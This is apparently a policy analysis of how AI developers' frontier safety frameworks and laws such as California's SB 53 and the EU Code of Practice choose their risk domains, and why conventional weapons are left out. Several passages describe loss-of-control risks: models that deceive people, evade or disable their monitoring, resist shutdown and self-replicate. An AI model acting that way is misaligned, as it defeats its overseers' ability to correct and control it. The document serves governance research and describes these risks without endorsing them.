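A risk threshold can make a large practical difference. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of what it would require before releasing a model that had crossed its threshold. The model would have to refuse or otherwise respond safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support biological weapons development. The minimum would be 40% when testers used typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Meta gives no comparable figures for radiological, nuclear or conventional weapons.

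Anthropic's voluntary policy covers even fewer weapons than its compliance framework. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Nuclear and radiological threats appear only in the compliance framework. If fear of penalties were keeping weapons out of the compliance framework, we'd expect the voluntary policy to cover more of them, since Anthropic could have added explosives there at much less legal risk. If the law affected Anthropic's list of weapons at all, it may have made the list longer.

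### Models that kill without supervision

Only OpenAI's framework, of the five full texts, repeats SB 53's pathway on serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision, which is the pathway that can cover conventional weapons. OpenAI lists these crimes under loss of control.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe how long and complex a task the model can complete, how well it can deceive people and whether it can evade monitoring. None of them mentions violence or the control of physical equipment, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model could presumably be good at flying armed drones but poor at hiding its reasoning, in which case the tiers would understate the danger.

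The other companies define loss of control more narrowly, as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta deliberately doesn't list possible harms. It argues that many of them may be unforeseeable, but that many of the ways they could happen involve the same kinds of failure, such as a model disabling the systems that monitor it. So it tests for those failures.

This is a sensible way to look for models that disobey their users, but the statute also covers models that follow instructions. Suppose a user gives a model control of armed drones, tells it to attack a crowd and walks away. The model does what the user wants, and the user could stop it at any time, so no control mechanism has failed. The killing may still have happened without meaningful supervision. Meta's drone scenario describes this sort of attack, but Meta has left it outside its thresholds. Microsoft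 hasn't yet set any thresholds for loss of control, and its thresholds for advanced autonomy mainly cover software and research tasks.

SB 53 thus gives developers a reason to think about conventional weapons, but most haven't explicitly taken it up. This may be because they already thought of loss of control as a problem of models that resist their operators, and fitted the statute's wording into that domain. A practice of covering only what the law lists wouldn't explain the gap, because the law lists unsupervised murder.

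### Work that a framework doesn't show

A company may assess conventional weapons without putting them in its framework. Google, Microsoft and Meta each write that they also have wider safety programmes for other risks. Anthropic has outside experts test its models on a range of topics in its usage policy. Any of these programmes could cover requests for bomb-making instructions.

Developers also withhold some details. Meta doesn't publish the full steps of its threat scenarios or all the capabilities a model would need to carry them out, because it is still working out how to balance openness against security. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A company that had studied missile guidance with a government agency would have good reasons not to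 publish the results.

But a secret threshold gives the public little protection. If Google had one for explosives, neither California's Attorney General nor a watchdog could check whether Google followed it. The published frameworks are therefore much better evidence of what developers have promised than of what they have studied.

The frameworks are even weaker evidence of why a company left a weapon out. A company might omit explosives because its lawyers feared another enforceable promise, because its researchers thought the risk was small, or because nobody raised the subject. The framework would read the same in each case. The best public clue is the company's own account of how it chose its domains.

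### How the developers selected their domains

Meta gives the clearest answer. A risk must meet four criteria to enter its framework:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently produce the outcome as described without general-purpose AI.
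- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or couldn't feasibly undo them.

Conventional bombs do not seem to meet Meta's requirement that a risk be net new, because people could already use them to kill many others before language models could help. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City, for example, killed 168 people in 1995. On this reading, Meta would leave out explosives even without SB 53.

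However, an outcome that already occurs without AI can still be net new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. One of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes is mass fraud and scams, which existed before AI but qualify because AI could run them for much less money or time. By the same reasoning, a bombing could be net new if a model let an unskilled person build a bomb that now takes expertise. Meta doesn't mention explosives, so it is unclear whether the company considered and rejected this argument.

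The other companies describe a process but no test that an outsider could apply. Microsoft tracks capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It says that internal and external experts advised it on which capabilities to track, and that risks below this level go to its wider programme. This implies that Microsoft either judged help with conventional weapons to fall below that level or never assessed it, but the company doesn't say which.

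Google attributes its choice to "early research" into where severe risks were most likely to arise, and mentions its own classifications of risk, internal experts and outside studies. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, but this does not explain why its list ends where it does.

Among the current frameworks, OpenAI's and xAI's contain the most direct evidence that law influenced a list of domains. OpenAI lists "legal and policy guidance and requirements" among the inputs to its risk assessment, together with its own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. xAI attributes its four domains to "early analysis", which it says in a footnote followed the EU Code of Practice. xAI therefore credits European rules rather than Californian ones.

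The law's definition may also affect which omissions companies explain, even where it doesn't determine which weapons they test for. OpenAI and Meta both explain why they have no threshold for nuclear weapons, but neither explains why it has none for explosives. Perhaps companies feel they must justify omitting a weapon only when the law and other developers list it. Meta's discussion of drones is a partial counterexample, since no competitor's framework includes that risk.

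Developers also appear to copy one another. xAI's framework defines CBRN risk and harmful manipulation in almost the same words as Google's, which came out ten weeks earlier. xAI's sentence about reviewing risk tiers also appears in the framework OpenAI published in May. OpenAI's framework does have tiers, so borrowing might explain why xAI refers to tiers that its own framework doesn't contain. Both companies may instead have used the same source.

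The companies are also connected less directly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic helped found. OpenAI takes advice from it, and Google and Microsoft cite its technical reports. One early judgement that conventional weapons can be left out could have spread through the industry, whether or not a statute contributed, so the six companies' similar lists don't amount to six independent judgements.

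### Provisions for adding domains

All five full texts allow for additional risk domains. Google writes that "we continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" in which severe harm may arise, and that it will update its approach as appropriate. xAI uses nearly the same sentence and adds elsewhere that "we may identify and assess other risks". To do so, it first lists the risks from training or deploying a model, then analyzes which ones are systemic.

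Microsoft says it looks for new risks through open-ended testing, research, literature reviews and incident monitoring, then assesses how severe and likely they are. OpenAI says its four categories are the ones it "currently" addresses, and it lets several executives and its Safety Advisory Group propose changes to the framework.

None of these four companies commits to adding a domain if specific conditions are met. Google could learn that a model had helped someone build an unusually destructive bomb, respond by improving the model's refusals instead of adding a domain, and still be following its framework. Outsiders would have no basis for objecting, because Google hasn't published what would make a risk serious enough to become a domain.

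Meta makes a firmer commitment, writing that it "will also include other risks" that its threat modelling identifies and that meet all four of its criteria. The process can draw on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, so a bombing in which the attacker had used a chatbot could start a review. Meta would then have to argue about scale, cost and the attacker's skill under its published criteria. It could later remove the risk from its framework if it decided that the criteria no longer applied.

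## What developers covered before the laws

Developers were leaving conventional weapons out of their safety policies two years before SB 53 became law, so the law can't be why they first did so. From July 2023, companies and governments drew up several lists of the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly all the lists include biological weapons and most include chemical ones, but none has a category for explosives, missiles or armed drones. Legislators could have copied the companies, or both could have drawn on a common source. The dates favour a common source, because companies and officials in Washington arrived at similar lists within a few months of each other in 2023, before SB 1047 or SB 53 existed.

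### The first lists, in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to red-team their major new models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists the subjects that needed most attention:

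- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or acquire;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of tool use, "including the capacity to control physical systems";
- the ability of models to copy themselves;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

This list leaves out nuclear and conventional weapons. Its item on physical systems doesn't mention weapons, though it could have led companies to test whether a model can fly an armed drone. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered much the same issues, so some resemblance between the commitments and the laws is unsurprising.

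Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It names two general sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, for example to create CBRN or cyber threats, and models that act autonomously and replicate. It does not list the control of physical systems separately.

The policy's threshold for misuse is broader than those examples. A model meets it if it substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. That wording doesn't exclude explosives, but Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few bombs could cause. Anthropic planned to start testing with biological weapons and then work with experts on CBRN, cyber and related threats.

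In the earliest company policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, for "substantial advice" and cited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Because the policy already drew on researchers and governments, it is hard to argue that companies invented the industry's list and legislators later copied it.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that listed dangers closely resembling those on Anthropic's list. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December. According to the change notes in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the original tracked all four kinds of CBRN weapon, cybersecurity, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI explains in the notes what happened to each category it moved or removed, and none of those categories covers conventional weapons.

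### How the executive order compares with SB 53

Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. It gives three examples of such tasks, and all three have a counterpart in SB 53.

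| | Executive order, October 2023 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Making it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight |
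| Loss of control | Evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Other crimes | Not listed | Unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Level of harm | A serious risk, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Type of list | Open ("such as by") | Closed ("any of the following") |

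The order and SB 53 cover weapons in much the same way, since expert-level help is most useful to non-experts. They differ more on cyberattacks, where the order includes models that help human hackers but SB 53 covers only models that act without supervision. SB 53 is broader on loss of control because it doesn't require deception.

For conventional weapons, the most important difference from SB 53 is that the order's three dangers are only examples, introduced by the words "such as by." Officials could have argued that a model very good at teaching novices to build truck bombs met the order's definition because it posed a serious risk to public safety. SB 53's definition does not allow that argument. The choice of CBRN weapons dates back to at least 2023, but the order did not limit the government to them.

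President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. SB 53, which became law eight months later, includes the three dangers from the order's definition.

### SB 1047 and its clause for other harms

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies made commitments at the Seoul summit that month, and METR says four more have since joined them. In August 2024, METR compared the policies then available and found that each set thresholds for abilities such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research.

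California's legislature was meanwhile debating SB 1047, which would have made developers guard against "critical harms". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June of that year, sets out the committee's proposed definition. A critical harm was any of the following:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
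- the same level of harm from a model that autonomously does what would be a serious or violent felony for a human;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The clause on other grave harms could have covered a vehicle bomb. The definition included harms that a model "caused or enabled", so it didn't matter that a human would plant the bomb. A developer's two main replies would have been that the casualties were too few to compare with the listed harms and that the bomber could have found the same information in public sources.

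An earlier draft covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee also pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the model's creator could just as easily have used a knife. It proposed a narrower exception only for publicly accessible information.

This decision about conventional violence was deliberate. The legislators' advisers saw that a law covering only harms that are hard to cause without AI would tend to leave out familiar weapons, which they considered a defect and tried to fix.

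Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he criticized the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The open-ended clause may have been hard to reconcile with that request, but Newsom didn't say so, and his objections don't seem to have been about it. SB 53 then appeared without the clause. The committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed more than a dozen ways amendments had narrowed it further, but its analysis gives no reason for the closed list.

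SB 53's list looks like the executive order's three dangers plus the autonomous crimes from SB 1047. This suggests that SB 53's drafters worked from earlier legal texts as much as from company policies. No company policy from 2023 or 2024 is known to have had a category for autonomous murder or theft, so the autonomous crimes probably did not come from company policies.

### Whether any developer responded to the clause

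No developer seems to have responded to SB 1047 by adding a category for other grave harms, even though the legislature had passed the bill and it could still have become law during the few weeks before the veto. Anthropic's next policy took effect on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after the veto. A summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists CBRN weapons and autonomous research as the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards.

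By May 2025, Anthropic had thresholds for fewer kinds of risk than either SB 1047 or SB 53 listed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but treats cyberattacks as needing more investigation. Both bills named cyberattacks, so Anthropic was not simply following California.

Other companies published their first frameworks in February 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Neither has a category for other harms of similar severity, although both companies said they might add risks later.

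This is only weak evidence about how companies respond to legislation. The relevant clause in SB 1047 was vague and the bill was vetoed, so developers had little reason to rewrite their policies. If it had become law, they might have asked the state what counted as comparable and then added explosives, or argued that nothing else was severe enough.

### Twelve policies and their weapons

METR's December 2025 comparison shows how widespread the omission was. It covers the twelve policies then available, which the companies were using after Newsom had signed SB 53 but before it took effect. Sorted by the weapons in the threat models METR lists, the policies fall into these groups:

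| Weapons named | Developers |
|---|---|
| All four CBRN types | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Chemical and biological | Meta, Naver, OpenAI |
| Biological only | G42, Magic |
| None | Cohere |

No conventional weapon appears in any of the twelve lists. Fear of California's penalties may not be the reason. Naver (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Cohere (Canada) have less reason to care about California, but their weapons lists are among the shortest. xAI's August 2025 policy, by contrast, includes all four CBRN types.

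The lists differ widely in other respects. Amazon includes automated AI research, Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere concentrates on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code. The Seoul commitments evidently left companies largely free to choose their own risks. Several added subjects that had little to do with weapons of mass destruction, and they could have added explosives in the same way.

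The variation among companies also makes it less convincing that legislators simply copied the industry's list of weapons. Half the companies did not name all four CBRN types, so legislators would first have had to choose which company's list to copy. They could have taken all four from either the executive order or SB 1047.

Companies also took ideas from governments. Microsoft traced its framework to the Seoul commitments, which companies made with government support. It also decided to screen every model whose initial training used more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 1047 had used the year before and SB 53 would use later.

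The companies' explanations for their lists support the same conclusion. Anthropic based its 2025 choice on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Meta wanted to concentrate on the "most urgent catastrophic outcomes" and not spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". That could be a reason to leave out drone swarms, but not bombs, because the risk from bombs is not theoretical.

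### How OpenAI chose its categories in April 2025

OpenAI gave the most precise account. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has "Tracked Categories", for which the company sets thresholds and tests models, and "Research Categories", which it studies without full thresholds. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI credited Meta's framework with helping to inform them, and three are nearly the same as Meta's: the risk must be plausible, net new (compared with the tools of about 2021), and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added one criterion and put a number on another:

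- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for severe harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, citing classified knowledge and physical barriers, as it does in its current framework.

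OpenAI cut its tracked weapons from four types to two before SB 53 became law. SB 1047 had listed all four in 2024, and SB 53 would list them again. OpenAI's framework includes "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the inputs to its risk assessment, but its explanation of the change does not mention California's bills on frontier models.

### Whether explosives would have met the criteria

If no law existed and OpenAI applied its criteria to a model that helps people build vehicle bombs, the risk would clearly count as plausible and the harm as instantaneous. The risk would probably count as measurable too. In its biological tests, OpenAI asks a model for critical information at each stage of making a weapon, and experts could write similar questions about explosives.

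Severity is a much bigger obstacle. A truck bomb in Mogadishu in October 2017, one of the deadliest bombings ever, killed nearly 600 people, which is well short of thousands. OpenAI's threshold also counts grave injuries, but a typical vehicle bomb would still fall far below it.

However, OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident. A model that taught many unskilled people to build bombs might contribute to thousands of deaths over several years. OpenAI could have made this argument about bombs, since it reasons in a similar way about biological and chemical weapons, where its "High" threshold concerns an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents.

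The other difficulty is the net new criterion, which is also an obstacle under Meta's framework. To meet it, OpenAI would have needed evidence that AI greatly changes who can build a powerful bomb. More sophisticated weapons, such as guided missiles, might meet the criterion more easily because few people can design one unaided. But they also require parts and testing that a model can't supply, which is part of OpenAI's argument about nuclear weapons.

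The criteria would probably have excluded ordinary explosives even if developers had not been considering any law. Anthropic's September 2023 policy already set the high bar for severity, so developers probably did not raise it to fit a California definition.

One reason not to rely too heavily on the criteria is that Meta and OpenAI published them in 2025, after OpenAI and others had chosen their first lists, so the criteria can't explain how those lists came about. Another is that they may partly be a justification for choices the industry had already made.

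The criteria also fit poorly with OpenAI's decision to keep chemical weapons. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people, far fewer than the Oklahoma City bomb the same year, although thousands sought medical treatment. Chemical weapons can kill thousands, as Iraq's attack on Halabja did in 1988, but an air force carried out that attack. OpenAI wrote that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it planned to use biological tests as the indicators for both. A developer that started from the long-established category of CBRN weapons would include nerve agents and exclude truck bombs, but one that started from the number of likely deaths might not have separated them.

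OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering autonomous targeting than to covering explosives. One of its Research Categories covers models that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and that commit illegal acts which together cause severe harm. A model that did all this and killed thousands of people with drones would seem to belong there. But a model that only directed drones well for its user would not, because it would lack the other abilities.

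### The gap between 60 deaths and thousands

SB 53's severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's was. A vehicle bomb that killed 60 people would meet the statute's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

The statute and the company policies leave out bombs for different reasons. OpenAI could say that a typical bombing was too small. Such a bombing is large enough under the statute, but helping with a bomb isn't a listed pathway. If legislators had combined the 50-casualty threshold with SB 1047's clause for other grave harms, developers would have had to consider explosives, and a severity threshold in the thousands would no longer have excused them.

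This is the strongest argument that SB 53's wording made a difference. The definition did not shorten any developer's list of weapons, but a lower bar for harm could have lengthened those lists, and the closed list of pathways prevented that. The argument concerns a law that California did not pass, though, and developers might still have excluded bombs on the grounds that they are not net new or that the information is already public.

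### What the drafters said they were doing

The California legislature openly built on industry practice. In one finding in the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, it calls safety frameworks an industry best practice but criticizes some developers' reporting as not consistent or sufficient. That criticism is about how much companies disclose and doesn't mention which weapons they cover. Another finding describes the dangers the legislature had in mind, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". These examples are close to the lists of 2023, and only biological attacks involve weapons.

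The Assembly committee had made a similar point about SB 1047, saying the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that "developers already claim to implement". The companies also wanted lawmakers to learn from them. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it hoped to "inform regulators about possible best practices".

When the committee analysed SB 53, however, it named the bill's inspirations as SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, but no company's policy. The expert group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee presented the listed pathways as following that advice, because each represents a capability that "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models.

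Marginal risk is close to what Meta and OpenAI call "net new" risk, and to the comparison Anthropic made in 2023 with search engines and textbooks. Legislators and companies could have found the same reasoning in several sources, which again favours the common-source explanation. The committee had found this reasoning too restrictive in 2024, when it raised the case of the stabbing robot.

The committee's explanation doesn't fully account for the list of weapons. Designing a missile guidance system or an unusually powerful explosive also took expert knowledge before frontier models, yet SB 53 covers neither. It does cover murder, which requires no expertise. The committee added that models can act with little or no human prompting, which better explains why the law includes crimes such as murder. But it never considered whether expert help with conventional weapons might meet its own criterion.

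Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize existing practices, and gave publishing a safety policy and releasing detailed system cards as examples. It said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. This supports the view that the law's duty to have a framework mirrored existing practice, but not that its choice of weapons did, since Anthropic didn't discuss that choice. Its suggested improvements to the bill included more detail about tests and a way for regulators to update the rules, but not a longer list of weapons.

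Like Anthropic, the bill's opponents don't seem to have objected to the list of weapons. In the committee's excerpt from their joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complain about the size of the companies covered, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines.

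## What developers changed after SB 53, and which law they followed

Since Newsom signed SB 53, the largest developers have all revised their frameworks, and none has added a threshold for a conventional weapon. The domains they added were mostly loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these two, SB 53 covers only loss of control, while the EU Code of Practice covers both, so the Code better explains the additions. The most informative case on weapons is xAI, which kept a promise about mass violence in the framework it wrote for SB 53, then dropped most of it in a version based on the EU Code.

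### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that a signatory must always assess:

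- **CBRN:** a model helps with attacks or accidents involving these weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model helps with large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuasion or deception distorts what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, compares this list with SB 53's. Only the Code includes manipulation, so a developer that adds it is more likely to be following Europe. A developer that adds murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model is more likely to be following California, because those crimes are only in SB 53.

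Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of past incidents and near misses. It then studies the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

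The sources it must consider come closer to covering conventional weapons than anything in SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". "Other such" could mean any weapon or only those as destructive as CBRN weapons. The ability to control physical systems is a separate entry.

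A signatory might put help with a vehicle bomb on its initial list of risks, because a bombing threatens public security. But to count as systemic, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small, old model could explain the bomb just as well, the developer could conclude that the risk isn't systemic. The risk from a model that designs missile guidance or flies armed drones would be harder to dismiss, because weaker models probably can't do those things. To classify that risk as systemic, the developer would still have to find that it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

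So the Code gives signatories a reason to consider conventional weapons but doesn't require them to set a threshold for any. Signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, so a company may have considered explosives and decided not to cover them without the public finding out.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the AI Act by other means. Kodama and Chen note that the Commission may expect such a company to compare its own measures with the Code's, so Meta has some reason to follow the Code, but less than the signatories.

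### Which domains each developer added

The table compares each developer's last framework before Newsom signed SB 53 with its later ones. The earlier versions, except Microsoft's, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

| Developer | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 | Domains added | Signed the EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | December 2025, with a longer list by July 2026 | Cyber offence; sabotage and loss of control; later, harmful manipulation | Yes |
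| Google | September 2025 | April 2026 | None | Yes |
| Meta | July 2025 | April 2026 | Loss of control | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | Loss of control; harmful manipulation | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May 2026 | Loss of control; harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons, in name only | Yes |
| xAI | August 2025 | December 2025 and June 2026 | Harmful manipulation, in June 2026 | Yes |

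For Anthropic and OpenAI, the table compares a voluntary policy with a compliance framework, because neither had a separate compliance framework before SB 53.

All five signatories now have a domain for manipulation, but Meta does not. SB 53 can't explain this difference. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code went beyond existing practice by requiring companies to consider specific types of risk, and the table supports that argument in the case of manipulation. Domains for loss of control are less informative because both laws cover that risk.

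Publication dates are weaker evidence of which law a developer followed. Anthropic and xAI published frameworks just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and both said they did so for that law. The other revisions came between February and June 2026, after California's deadline but before the EU began enforcing its rules in August, so they could have been late responses to SB 53 or preparation for the EU rules.

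### xAI's promise about mass violence

In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) included a commitment that covered conventional weapons. The company said its models would apply heightened safeguards to requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, the use of weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. One example was a request for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence, which would include asking how to blow up a crowded building with a truck bomb.

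xAI had not copied this promise from SB 53, which was still a bill and didn't mention terrorism. The framework may have borrowed from legislation in another way, however. It focused particularly on events causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act two months earlier with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

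xAI published its next version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI stated that this framework complied with the law and quoted the full definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote. It also replaced its own figure of 100 deaths with the legal definition. But it wrote that the risks it covered included and were "not limited to" that definition, and it kept the promise about large-scale violence and terrorism.

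xAI knew SB 53's definition but left a broader promise in a document that California's Attorney General could enforce. Under anchoring, we would expect a company writing for the law to trim its promises to fit the definition. The law's visible effect was to make part of xAI's framework stricter, since the new threshold was 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law also led xAI to cover murder by an AI acting without human supervision, which its old focus on weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism had left out.

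The promise had little behind it, though. xAI named four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for misuse:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- BioLP-bench asks a model to find the mistake in a biology protocol.
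- Cybench sets 40 hacking challenges.

xAI wrote that such benchmarks measured its models' resistance to facilitating large-scale violence and terrorism, but none of the four covers explosives, firearms or drones. The only numerical condition for release that concerned misuse was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. xAI described its filters as protection against weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. A request about a truck bomb would therefore have depended mainly on the model's training to refuse. xAI also reserved the right to let trusted users have information that was already easy to find, or to allow requests for such information generally; its wording isn't clear.

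xAI rewrote the framework in June 2026. xAI now organises it around the EU Code's four risks and analyses each one in the Code's five steps, in the same order and with almost the same names: model-independent information, model evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and monitoring after release. Heightened safeguards now apply when a user shows intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. The new example is a request for help with making chemical warfare agents. The word "terrorism" has gone, and "large-scale violence" survives only in a statement of aims.

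The new structure may have caused the cut. The older versions had one long section on malicious use, where a sentence about violence of any kind fitted well, but the EU's four domains have no obvious place for it. When xAI moved the sentence under the heading for CBRN risks, the words about violence and terrorism no longer matched it, and an editor may have deleted them.

Another possibility is that xAI wanted to promise less because SB 53 had made its promises enforceable. By June it had also seen the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking a framework. Wanting to promise less would explain why xAI also removed the names of its misuse benchmarks and the limit of 1 in 20 answers, neither of which concerned conventional weapons. If so, SB 53 narrowed xAI's coverage through its penalties rather than its definition.

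The structural explanation seems more likely for the words about violence, since xAI credits the EU Code for its list of domains and had kept those words in the version it wrote for SB 53. But a company can also use a reorganisation to remove awkward promises. The best evidence would be a published justification like the one SB 53 requires for material changes.

xAI's testing moved towards the European list before its framework did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes an assessment of harmful manipulation and says the company carried it out in accordance with its framework. The framework then in force was the December version, which had no such domain. Signing the Code hadn't changed the list at once either: xAI announced its decision to sign three weeks before the August 2025 framework, which also lacked a domain for manipulation.

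### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds manipulation

OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, even though its recent models had reached the "medium" level for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A commentator on the forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a subject for research.

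Thirteen months later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, most likely because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its mind about the risk. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability threshold for it and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

OpenAI's addition is the clearest case of a law changing a developer's list, because the new category is close to one the company had publicly removed. It also suggests that if a law named conventional weapons, developers would probably add a heading for them, but a company that doubted the risk might write very little under it.

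OpenAI took the framework's wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft from SB 53 and placed it under loss of control. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion also come from SB 53. The description of CBRN risks, however, follows the EU Code almost word for word. The main CBRN thresholds come from neither law. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities that OpenAI had already published in April 2025.

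OpenAI's example of harm is now just over 50 deaths, so it can't dismiss a typical bombing as too small, as it could under its voluntary policy. Yet it did not add explosives. It may still believe that AI adds little to the danger from bombs. Or it may have taken both the lower figure and the list of dangers from the laws, without asking which other weapons could kill 50 people. If so, the laws helped keep OpenAI's list short by providing a ready-made one. This would be a mild form of anchoring, and Europe's list would have contributed to it.

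### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

A separate compliance framework lets a company limit its promises under SB 53 while it keeps experimenting elsewhere. Anthropic separated its documents before the law took effect. OpenAI was slower, and it had to defend wording in its Preparedness Framework that it had itself called ambiguous in the February 2026 dispute that Nolan reported.

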